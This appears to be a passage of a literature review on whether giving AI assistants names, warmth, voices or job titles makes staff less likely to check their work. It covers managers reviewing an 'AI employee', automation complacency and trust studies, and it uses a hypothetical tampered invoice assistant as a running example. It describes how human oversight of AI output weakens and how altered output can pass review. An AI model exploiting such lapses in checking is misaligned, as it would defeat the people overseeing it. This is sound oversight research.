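The AI-employee description differs from the tool description in more than personification. The tool has no name and the manager has only recently started using it, while ALEX-3 has a name, six months on the team, a reporting line and a place on the organization chart. ALEX-3 also drafted the documents itself, whereas in the tool version the manager drafted them with the tool's help. Any of these differences could have affected how carefully people read, and the experiment cannot show which did.

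Six months of service might matter most, because a manager could reasonably assume that a firm would have removed an assistant that kept making mistakes. An unnamed tool with six months of good work might produce this complacency just as easily.

The human-employee description helps narrow this down, since Alex also has a name, six months on the team and a manager. Those details did not reduce checking when the author was a person, though they might for software. The descriptions also differ slightly in that only Alex is called a recent hire, which could matter because a manager might watch someone new more closely.

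The experiment is a weak test of the effect of human-like character. The name "ALEX-3" could belong to the third version of a product, and managers never talked to it. They saw documents with no voice, face or first-person writing. The experiment mostly varied ALEX-3's position in the organisation, so a null result here does not rule out an effect from a warmer assistant that chats with staff all day.

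### Why reports disagree about the size of the fall

Four accounts of the study give three different percentages, all for what seems to be the same finding:

- The draft of March 2026 by Wiles and colleagues gives a fall of about 16%.
- Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, put it at 18% fewer errors identified.
- The version dated 1 July 2026 has a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and again gives about 16%, according to HCAMag.
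- Heil gives 17% fewer errors from a version subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Accountability*.

Part of the confusion is over what the percentage measures. The 16% in the March draft is a fall in F1, which also depends on false alarms. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell from 0.37 to 0.30, or about 19%. The 17% and 18% figures may be recall results from a slightly different sample or model, but this is a guess, because Boston Consulting Group's summary of the article by Kropp and colleagues does not explain the calculation.

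Leaving out the subgroup matters much more than a difference of a point or two, which hardly matters when the estimate is this uncertain. That summary gives the 18% figure as a result for managers in general, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also describes the finding as though it applied to everyone who read about an AI employee. In the March draft, recall fell by less than 1% across all managers.

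Rogelberg adds that people in the AI-employee group reported 7% more concern about losing their jobs and 10% less trust in how their employer would use AI. But in the March draft, the label had no significant effect on job worries. Both figures probably come from the earlier survey, where managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate were more worried about both issues. Krass describes the same 16% fall in F1 as a drop in "monitoring intensity", which wrongly suggests that the figure comes from timing or tracking the managers' reading.

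### Can a second review make up for the missed errors?

At chart firms, managers who read about ALEX-3 caught fewer errors but asked for more help. A firm might be no worse off if the extra reviewers caught the errors the managers missed. Heil notes that the researchers did not observe any later review or the final quality of the documents, so we can only work through an example.

Let r be the share of errors the first manager catches, e the chance that the manager asks for another review, and q the share of the remaining errors that the second reviewer catches. The share caught in total is:

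D = r + e(1 − r)q

Suppose the second reviewer works independently and catches 37% of the remaining errors, the average for the tool group at chart firms. With the tool description, the two reviewers together catch 0.37 + (0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37), or about 49% of errors. With the AI-employee description, they catch 0.30 + (0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37), which is also about 49%. But the AI-employee description requires 172 reviews for every 100 sets of documents, compared with 150 for the tool description.

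The totals match by coincidence. The AI-employee description leads to slightly more errors caught overall if the second reviewer catches more than 37% of the remaining errors, and fewer if they catch less than that. The table shows the totals under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the second review | Tool: total caught | AI employee: total caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 37% of remaining errors | 49% | 49% |
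| Reviewer catches 50% of remaining errors | 53% | 55% |
| Reviewer is also less careful with an AI employee's work and catches 30% | 49% | 45% |
| Reviewer tends to miss the same errors and catches half as many of those left | 43% | 39% |
| Review is free and 97% of managers ask for it | 60% | 55% |
| No second review takes place | 37% | 30% |

The third row seems quite likely in practice. A colleague at the same firm also knows ALEX-3 as an employee and might read its work just as lightly, especially after hearing that a manager has already looked at it. The result in the fifth row is less obvious. When there is no downside to asking for another review, nearly everyone asks, whatever the label, so the AI-employee group gets no more reviews than the others to make up for its weaker first check.

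Some requests for a second review that look like avoiding responsibility were sensible. Under the experiment's rules, managers who had caught fewer than half of the errors were right to ask for help, and most managers were in that group. At chart firms, describing the AI as an employee made managers about 17 points more likely to decide correctly whether to ask. If managers mostly ask after a poor first review, the second reviewer will also have more errors to find, and the total will be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

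But managers may have other motives for asking. In the later version that Heil describes, Wiles and colleagues compare escalation to a game of hot potato and point out that a request "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". Kropp told Rogelberg that such requests create more work for someone else in the organisation. A real colleague who is busy might turn down half of them, in which case total detection would be 43% for the tool and 39% for the AI employee, as in the fourth row.

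A second review adds little protection against tampering if the reviewer only rereads the altered memo. It helps if they open the original invoice or contact the supplier. If neither manager does this, the two approvals on file may make people at the firm think it is safer than it is.

### A named human owner for each agent

Wiles and colleagues' main proposal is that every AI agent should have a named person who answers for its work. They also propose minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and rules to stop managers from asking for a second review instead of checking properly themselves. They do not tell firms to remove agents from their organisation charts. Kropp also told Rogelberg that firms can keep the names and the chart, provided they manage the change in behaviour that follows.

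The proposal follows from the accountability explanation, but it remains untested because nobody in the experiment had a named owner to think about. It could backfire if the owner of Heath Ledger is someone in the technology department, because the finance manager who signs the memos would then have another person to blame. A firm would do better to state in writing that the manager who approves the payments is responsible for checking them, even if someone else looks after the software.

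An owner could be more useful against tampering than against ordinary error, if they have access to the assistant's instructions and past decisions. A manager who finds a strange memo then knows whom to tell. An owner gives little protection if they did the tampering.

How the firm treats the owner also matters. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends that firms spell out who can override an AI system and how escalation works, and that they let staff report near misses without fear of punishment. If the owner of Heath Ledger is penalized for every mistake it makes, the owner has a good reason to correct the next odd-looking invoice and tell no one, which leaves whatever altered the memo in place.

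## Names, first-person speech and warmth in chat assistants

The managers in the ALEX-3 experiment never talked to the supposed author of the documents they reviewed. Staff who use a chat assistant, by contrast, encounter its human qualities in every answer, through its tone, its voice or its use of "I". Researchers who study these cues usually ask people how human the assistant seems or how much they trust it. Far fewer record whether people check its answers, which is what matters to a firm that relies on a manager's signature. Almost all the experiments involve ordinary errors or no errors.

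### A warm chatbot beside a search engine

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did record whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. The wrong answers were mistakes that chatbots really make. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or go to any other site or AI. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

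Participants were randomly assigned either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, with the same facts. They opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.7 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8, so even the neutral version seemed fairly friendly.

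Whether people checked answers depended mostly on the person. Excluding AI sources, 82 participants opened a web page for every question, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for some questions. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This suggests that people cannot sense which fluent answers need checking, which would make tampering harder to catch.

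Participants also described their habits inaccurately. Afterwards, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, but only about half as many had opened web pages selectively. Some may have consulted another AI instead, but the gap is another reason to be wary of surveys that ask workers how often they check.

Of the things the researchers measured, trust in chatbots best predicted checking. A rough conversion of their model suggests that an average participant opened a web page for just over half of the questions, while someone one standard deviation more trusting did so for about a third. Trusting participants were more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to check it.

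Yazan and colleagues call this "prior" trust, but they measured it after the task. Someone who had looked things up and found the chatbot wrong three times could well have reported less trust. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, rather than trust having lowered checking. *Verification Without Distrust*, published two months later, in July 2026, points out that the earlier work it reviews never directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday, back-and-forth chatbot use.

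Warmth had no detectable effect on checking. By the same rough conversion, the warm group's rate of opening web pages was about 4 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 points lower to 8 points higher. That interval includes fairly large effects. Because most people either always or never check, an experiment would need roughly 320 people per group to detect a 10-point difference reliably, and this one had about 100.

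The model also compares people who reported the same level of trust. If warmth makes people trust a chatbot more, and trust makes them check less, this comparison would miss that effect.

Participants were more likely to agree with the warm chatbot when it was wrong (p = .030). A typical participant would accept an estimated half or so of its wrong answers, compared with about a third without the warmth. Yazan and colleagues think warmth makes people more likely to believe the chatbot when sources conflict and they are unsure whom to believe. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

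The effect is probably not specific to errors, though. Agreement with correct answers rose by nearly as much, and the rise narrowly missed significance (p = .057). People seem to have needed more evidence before rejecting a friendly chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong, which in signal-detection terms is a change in criterion. The warm group was not significantly less accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who sided with the chatbot might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

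People who checked more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. A manager who can check the original invoice has a much better source. The participants may also have been unusual, since most people who started the survey left when asked to install the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that it was tracking them.

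### Advisers that speak for an organisation

An employer's own assistant has an advantage over a public chatbot because the employer appears to vouch for it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on what people do when an AI adviser invents an answer. It focuses mainly on advisers that speak for an organisation, including the knowledge tools employers give their staff.

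They distinguish between scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can doubt an answer and use it anyway. All 18 experiments in their main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two scepticism. When people in these experiments follow fewer wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they checked more or became less willing to take advice.

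Few of these experiments involved a real organisation's adviser. Blanchard and colleagues say that a branded interface may make it harder for users to judge how far to trust an answer, but that researchers have barely studied this. They also warn that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its output as checked. Wiles similarly suggests that managers assume their firm would not have given them a bad AI employee.

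General warnings seem to do little to counter that impression. In one experiment in the review, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much of its diagnostic advice they took. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific false claims AI had generated.

One study in the review comes closer to tampering. Liu and colleagues inserted plausible false information into a language model's responses without telling the 77 people using it to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The people who relied on it too much often pasted whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly at the start. Some hesitated over the false information and then accepted it. The study did not vary how human the assistant seemed.

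Giving an assistant its own identity does not make it legally responsible for what it says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the misleading information the chatbot had given a customer.

### Trust ratings and decisions

Other experiments confirm that warmth improves people's opinion of an assistant. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) covers more than 2,000 interactions by 115 people. Warmer models scored higher on every measure, including human-likeness and trust. People also placed more trust in more competent models but did not find them more human. So a rise in trust does not show that people have started to see the assistant as a colleague.

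Decisions do not always follow these ratings. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an AI's warmth and how far it adapted to the user's context. Participants said whether they approved of what experts had recommended, talked to the AI and then decided again. In every version, between 38% and 44% switched from approving the recommendations to rejecting them. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted who would move away from the experts.

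Human-like design had a clearer effect on writing. In an experiment reported in *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements*, 397 people did personal and professional writing tasks with AI systems that seemed more or less human. With the more human-like design, participants rated the AI more trustworthy and kept more of its text, especially in professional tasks. They also tended to underestimate how much the AI had contributed.

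That last result fits poorly with the idea that people attribute a personified assistant's mistakes to the assistant. A manager who thinks they wrote most of a memo may feel more responsible for it, or may skip checking it because they believe they already know what it says. The experiment measured how much AI text people used, which does not show whether they read it critically.

Some evidence points the other way. Blanchard and colleagues include an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in which people took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed invented answers with correct ones. People were less susceptible to the invented answers when the chatbot was polite. Politeness differs from warmth, though, and a courteous chatbot without emojis might sound more like a careful professional than a friend.

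Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested a human-like financial decision aid on 1,256 people. The human-like design indirectly lowered the risk they perceived, through its effect on trust. Perceived risk is also a rating, but someone who sees less risk in a payment has less reason to check it.

### Voice and "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports the largest experiment on how an assistant speaks. In it, 2,165 US adults put 20 prewritten questions on health, careers, medication, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Some only read the answers, while others also heard them in a computer-generated voice. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical.

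The voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, or whether they said they would check an answer against other sources. Participants who saw the system as more human also tended to rate it as more trustworthy. But the voice made the system seem more human without making it seem more trustworthy, so that link may only mean that some people give machines higher ratings on every scale.

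The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The paper's abstract mentions only the favourable result. Using "I" generally did not affect whether people said they would check the answers. The one exception was travel answers that were also read aloud, which people were slightly more inclined to say they would check. The versions differed by only one or two words at the start of each answer, which participants may have stopped noticing after a few questions.

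Stated intentions are weak evidence of whether people would actually check. The participants knew that they would not take the medication or go on the trip, and they could answer "yes" to a question about validation without having to check anything.

### A name and a face in hiring

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, varied an assistant's identity in a task much closer to office work. About 750 people played recruiters and decided which candidates to interview. They saw each candidate's grades and work experience, along with an AI's recommendation. For some participants the AI was Maya, with a photograph of a woman and the pronoun "she". For others it was ZAX-D2, with a picture of a robot, or "AI", with no picture.

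Sánchez Olszewski expected people to follow Maya more. They followed her slightly less, as the table shows.

| Participants included | Agreement with Maya, compared with "AI" | Agreement with ZAX-D2, compared with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.9 points (p = .18) | −2.3 points (p = .11) |
| Passed at least one attention check | −2.4 points (p = .09) | −1.7 points (p = .25) |
| Passed both attention checks | −4.0 points (p = .04) | −3.6 points (p = .07) |

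The paper overstates this as a significant effect of human-like design. Only one of the six comparisons reaches the usual 5% level, and that comparison leaves out about half of the participants. The robot had almost the same effect as the woman, so if the result is real, it comes from giving the AI an identity of any kind. The result does fit the prediction that people see a personified assistant as less objective than other machines.

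Agreement also doesn't show whether people checked the advice, because someone could reject Maya's advice with or without studying the candidate's record. The attention checks provide slight evidence on this, because they replaced the usual question with one about the candidate's details, such as whether she had specialised in arts at school. In the Maya group, 51% passed both checks, compared with 45% in the "AI" group. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that a name and a face made people read less carefully.

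An earlier experiment that Sánchez Olszewski cites had the opposite result. People trusted a diabetes app more when it showed a picture of a doctor. Maya's photograph suggested no profession. A human face may increase trust only when it implies expertise, in which case the job title could matter more than the name.

### The job title "assistant"

*When does the “assistant” heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) compared job titles in three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read a short description of an AI and rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to use it.

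| Task | Lower title | Willingness | Higher title | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday work tasks | Task assistant | 5.14 | Task manager | 5.46 |
| Tutoring | Teaching assistant | 5.22 | Teacher | 5.54 |
| Improving a credit score | Credit assistant | 5.02 | Credit analyst | 4.63 |

The higher title did better for the first two tasks but worse for the third, which people in a separate test had rated as the most critical. Human-likeness ratings followed the same pattern, and the credit analyst seemed less human than the credit assistant. Yanit argues that people look for a helper when the stakes are high and feel threatened by an AI that outranks them.

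The three differences are each about a third of a point and only just significant. Besides the stakes, the job titles also differed between experiments ("analyst" versus "manager" or "teacher"), and the credit experiment showed no picture of the product. Some feature of the credit task other than the stakes could have caused the reversal.

If the pattern holds, calling Heath Ledger an "accounts payable assistant" might make finance staff more willing to use it than calling it an "analyst". That willingness would be weak evidence of whether they would open the invoice. Participants never used the AI or saw any of its work, and employees often have no choice about which system their firm adopts.

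### What technology workers noticed

Díaz and colleagues held seven focus groups with 30 US technology workers in late 2023. The participants were giving opinions about the chatbots of that time, but their comments suggest ways human-like language could hide a fault without making anyone more trusting. One content manager said that an assistant that answers like a person is easy to use, but that this "does make it harder to detect errors", because a good-sounding answer is tempting to accept.

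The same person noticed that ChatGPT made common human comma mistakes, and said of its errors that "it almost makes it more human". This slightly supports the conjecture that staff will attribute a personified assistant's odd output to an innocent mistake.

Policy analysts in the groups worried about outside fraudsters using AI to deceive people, not about deception through a firm's own assistant. They said the old advice to look for typos or slow replies no longer helps because AI-written material has neither. Staff face a similar problem with a tampered assistant, since its altered memos can be as fluent as its unaltered ones.

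### Which cues have changed checking

| Cue | Seemed more human | Trust and similar ratings | Agreement or willingness to use | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Yes | Higher | More agreement with wrong answers in one experiment | No detectable change in pages opened |
| Voice | Yes | Answers seemed more accurate, overall trustworthiness unchanged | Not measured | No change in stated intention |
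| "I" | No | Higher for medication, lower for careers | Not measured | No general change in stated intention |
| Name, face and pronoun | Not reported | Not reported | Slightly less agreement, mostly not significant | Not measured |
| Higher job title | Yes for everyday tasks and tutoring, no for credit | Competence ratings followed human-likeness | Higher for everyday tasks and tutoring, lower for credit | Not measured |

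None of these cues has been shown to change how often people check, and most have not been tested for it. Only warmth's effect on actual checking has been recorded, in one small experiment. The experiment lasted about 20 minutes, so it could not show how people treat an assistant after months of good work or repeated failures.

Warmth could help tampering succeed even if people check as often as before. A manager might open the original invoice, see that it conflicts with Heath Ledger's memo and ask about the difference. A friendly assistant with a plausible explanation may persuade the manager to accept the memo. Many of the participants who sided with the warm chatbot's wrong answers had used the search engine available to them.

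## Human-like agents whose reliability falls

An assistant that someone tampers with after months of good work resembles an automated system that starts to fail after a long reliable period. Psychologists have studied such systems since the early 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and later with human-like advisers. Nearly all the failures in these experiments were ordinary errors. Participants often found out about them, but an employee usually would not find out about the failures of a tampered assistant.

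### Steady automation and missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

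For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. When watching the systems was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

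Some of the people who became complacent worked with a routine that was consistently poor. Reviewers may therefore relax even when an assistant isn't excellent, as long as it is consistent. The failures were also omissions, similar to a memo that doesn't mention a duplicate invoice.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A second reviewer who has used the same assistant for months may therefore be no more alert than the first.

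The flight simulator routine in the cockpit experiment had no name or persona, so a firm should expect complacency even if it calls its assistant "the invoice tool". The question is whether human qualities make complacency worse once the system starts to fail.

### Advice that gets worse

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The effect was larger when participants were more uncertain.

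That last result is worrying for the accounts payable example. A manager who must judge whether a supplier's explanation is plausible has much more uncertainty than one who can easily compare a memo with the invoice, and might keep trusting a human-like assistant for longer. The advice in the experiments was unreliable by design, but participants had no reason to suspect tampering.

An agent that loses trust more slowly does not always end up more trusted. Cohen, Demir and colleagues (2021) note in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that de Visser's participants initially trusted the less human-like agents more. Suppose trust in a computer falls from 8 out of 10 to 4, while trust in an avatar falls from 6 to 4. Trust in the avatar has fallen less, but people now trust the two equally. A firm would want to know which assistant people still believe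 after it has become unreliable, which the rate of decline alone does not show.

The trust people report may also differ from how they behave. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which giving an adviser in a cooperative game a more human-like appearance raised the trust people reported but had no effect on what they did.

Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, later tried to reproduce trust resilience and found little evidence of it for any agent they tested. They asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, received a recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then 0%. Trust declined differently across the agents.

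The replication is not decisive either. Every participant worked with all four agents, so watching one fail could have made them warier of the others, which would shrink any difference between them. If the words were divided equally, each person also saw only six words from each agent at each level of reliability. Still, a firm should not assume that a name or a face reliably slows the loss of trust.

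### Why people might forgive a colleague sooner

The usual explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and humans to make mistakes, so an error by a machine surprises them more and does more damage to their trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people abandoned simple algorithms after minor mistakes and punished them more harshly than they punished human advisers. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. If a human-like assistant seems more like a colleague, people may give it some of the tolerance they give colleagues.

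Cohen and colleagues describe a related theory that people first judge another person on short-term reliability and only later come to have faith in them. In this theory, trust in machines develops in the reverse order, starting as faith and later depending on how reliable the machine is in a given situation. People who treat an assistant as a colleague might therefore develop a settled trust in it that a few errors would not shake.

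A small calculation shows how much expectations could matter. Suppose a manager is 95% sure that an assistant is sound, and thinks that if it is faulty, half of its memos will be wrong. Each error the manager discovers should change the odds as follows:

new odds that it is sound = old odds × (error rate if sound ÷ error rate if faulty)

If the manager expects a sound machine to get one memo in 100 wrong, a single error reduces their confidence from 95% to about 28%. If they expect a sound colleague to get one in ten wrong, the same error reduces it only to 79%. A second error would reduce it to 43%, which is still higher than their confidence in the machine after one error.

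Both managers reason correctly from what they expect, but a job title doesn't indicate how often the software makes mistakes. A manager who considers more errors normal because of the title will take longer to suspect that something has changed.

This explanation may be weaker than it was in 2016, because many people now expect AI to make mistakes. If they no longer think an unnamed chatbot is close to perfect, giving it a name should make less difference to how forgiving they are. Forgiveness of human error also cannot easily explain the results of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, in which AI agents advised people on simulated life-or-death decisions. The agents introduced themselves as fallible, which should have ruled out any expectation of perfection, and their advice was random. Participants still often changed their minds when an agent disagreed, and human-like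 social interaction raised trust modestly.

### Polite machines and silent ones

A machine's good manners can affect how much people trust it, even when it has no human character. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, tested 16 people, some of them pilots, on a flight simulator. An automated aid flagged possible engine faults and showed which readings to check. Its advice was correct for either 60% or 80% of malfunctions.

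The polite version gave a five-second warning before offering advice, stayed silent if the participant was already making the right check, and waited for them to finish before moving on. The rude version interrupted without warning and urged the next step too early. One participant said, "I hated it when it kept interrupting me".

People trusted the polite aid more and diagnosed more faults correctly with it. Their diagnoses with the polite aid at 60% reliability were almost as good as with the rude one at 80%. Politeness raised trust without making the aid's advice more accurate, which makes trust a weaker guide to reliability. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that people trusted the polite aid so much that they stopped thinking, since their diagnoses also improved.

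The polite aid may have helped only because it interrupted less. Parasuraman and Miller tested this by giving four other people general reminders instead of specific instructions. Intrusive reminders had no significant effect on performance or trust, but four people are too few to rule out an effect. The experiment also compared two fixed levels of reliability, so it did not test whether people notice when a polite aid becomes less reliable.

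Manners may matter more for office assistants than for engine monitors. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that good etiquette has positive effects on trust and reliance, especially when the technology is personified.

Parasuraman and Miller also discuss the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its satellite navigation antenna frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without correcting for wind and tide. The display did not make the change obvious, and the officers kept trusting the map while the ship veered miles off course. The accident cost $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

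Parasuraman and Miller suggest that the crew took silence to mean the signal was fine, because a human navigator would have told them about losing it. This is their interpretation of an accident, and no experiment backs it up. If they are right, giving an assistant a job title could strengthen the expectation that it will report problems. A manager may assume that Heath Ledger would mention a change in how it handles a supplier, as a conscientious clerk would. The ship's failure was an ordinary malfunction, but an assistant whose instructions someone has secretly changed would be no more likely to warn its users.

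### Faces, voices and useful information

The pooled evidence on human-like design suggests fairly small effects on trust. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies, published between 1996 and 2005, of automation with human-like faces. Having a face explained about 2% of the variation both in ratings, such as trust and likeability, and in behaviour, such as task performance. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. More realistic faces had an even smaller effect on ratings and none on behaviour.

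Yee and colleagues worried that even these effects might arise because participants behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) did a larger meta-analysis of human-like robots, covering 78 studies and about 6,000 people. They found a medium positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robots, and they found no benefit for task performance.

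Newer studies are no more consistent. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) includes four experiments that varied human-like qualities. Several found either no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. A fifth study, of people who already used a virtual assistant, found that those who saw it as more human also trusted its integrity more. This is a correlation, and trusting an assistant may well lead people to see it as more human. A thesis from Lund University, *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, concludes that people may base trust more on how an agent performs than on how human it looks or acts.

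These averages combine very different tasks, so we can learn little from them about an assistant that was reliable and then changed. Carter and colleagues' theory applies more directly. They argue that trust depends on how well people can predict a system's errors. A human-like face may raise expectations at first, but the effect should fade as people see the system's results. Human-like features should help in the long run only if they indicate when the system is likely to be wrong.

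In one experiment, 98 students tried to identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from an aid called SAM. The analysis covered 93 of them. SAM had a man's name and voice in every version, but appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. Its voice was flat, rose and fell at random, or rose only when its advice was wrong. Overall, half of its advice was wrong, and participants learned the right answer after every ship.

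Carter and colleagues used d′ to measure how well people could tell SAM's good advice from its bad advice. They counted accepting good advice as a hit and accepting bad advice as a false alarm.

| Version of SAM | Average d′ |
|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 |
| Humanoid robot | 3.06 |
| Flat voice | 2.06 |
| Voice that rose and fell at random | 2.16 |
| Voice that rose when the advice was wrong | 4.54 |

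SAM's appearance made no detectable difference to trust or to this score. Only the informative voice helped. The randomly varying voice did not, although it seemed more human than the flat one.

The test of appearance is weaker than it seems, because participants did not rate the humanoid robot as more human than the lens, though another 17 people who saw both pictures did. Participants also knew from the start that SAM struggled in haze and fog, so they had no reason to expect perfection. If people forgive human-like agents more because they expect less of them, this warning would remove most of the difference.

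The informative voice helped because it always signalled SAM's errors correctly. People learned to rely on it, and their scores improved during the experiment. A tampered assistant could give altered advice in the confident tone that had always gone with good advice. Staff who had learned to listen for hesitation would then be worse off than those who had learned to ignore it, though the experiment did not test this.

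*Do not fear your robot overlords* comes closer to tampering because the researchers deliberately gave participants false information. Participants watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement misled them in either of two experiments, even when the researchers drew participants' attention to their own trust in the robot. However, the robot had no record of good work for participants to rely on.

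### A teammate that keeps failing

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, but Cohen and colleagues followed 22 teams for ten 40-minute missions, in two sessions a week or two apart. Each two-person team, a navigator and a photographer, worked with a pilot by text chat to photograph targets from a remotely controlled aircraft. They believed the pilot was an AI, but it was a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary.

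Every mission after the first included a fault in someone's display and a failure by the pilot, such as giving wrong information. The last mission also included a simulated hijacking of the aircraft. Over time, teams got better at overcoming the display faults but worse at overcoming the pilot's failures. Experience with a failing teammate therefore did not teach people to cope with its failures, although the researchers do not report how much of the decline came from teams not noticing them.

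Photographers' trust in the pilot fell between the two sessions (p = .048). Navigators' trust, which had started lower, did not clearly change. Photographers had to negotiate height and speed with the pilot, while navigators mostly sent it information. The photographers may have lost trust because they dealt with the consequences of its failures. Similarly, an accounts clerk who argues with suppliers about payments might notice a change in an AI assistant before a manager who only signs its memos.

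Cohen and colleagues also counted how often people spoke to the pilot as a person, for instance by calling it "he" or saying "please", and how often they called it "it" or "the synthetic agent". They suggest that repeated failures made the pilot seem more like a tool. If so, people would personify an assistant less as it failed, which would limit the harm personification could do.

The evidence for this is weak. Neither kind of language changed significantly overall. The researchers reported seven significant differences between individual missions, but they did not correct for the number of comparisons. Ten missions allow 45 comparisons for each kind of language, so chance alone would produce four or five significant differences across the two kinds. Cohen and colleagues also mention an experiment by Salem and colleagues that suggests the opposite, possibly because a robot's odd behaviour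 made it seem more alive.

None of the teams worked with a more or less human-like pilot, so the study cannot show whether personification affects how people handle failures.

### Reliance after errors by generative AI

Anthis and colleagues tested how people respond to errors by a current AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five failed. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed, saw the result and read a summary of how often the tool had failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

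The rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth, so someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration should have bid the amounts in the last column.

| Failures shown in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People relied on the tool less after seeing more errors, but they adjusted much less than the errors seemed to justify. Between one failure and five, the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents, even though participants had seen every error and a summary of the total. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since participants had to write their own instructions and might have doubted their own skill.

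The low bids after a single failure also suggest that these participants did not expect the tool to be near-perfect. They reacted less drastically to its errors than research on algorithm aversion would predict.

The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a person would rarely fail at something easy. The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People's ratings of how useful AI would be did fall further after easy failures, so ratings and behaviour again differed. Neither result supports a strong claim that people forgive errors that look human. The tool had no name or personality, and its errors looked ordinary, though the researchers had arranged them.

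### Apologies

A manager who finds an odd memo will often ask the assistant about it, and the reply may matter more than the assistant's name. In experiments by de Visser and colleagues, human-like attempts to repair trust largely removed the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human. Cohen and colleagues take this to mean an agent's words may affect trust more than its looks.

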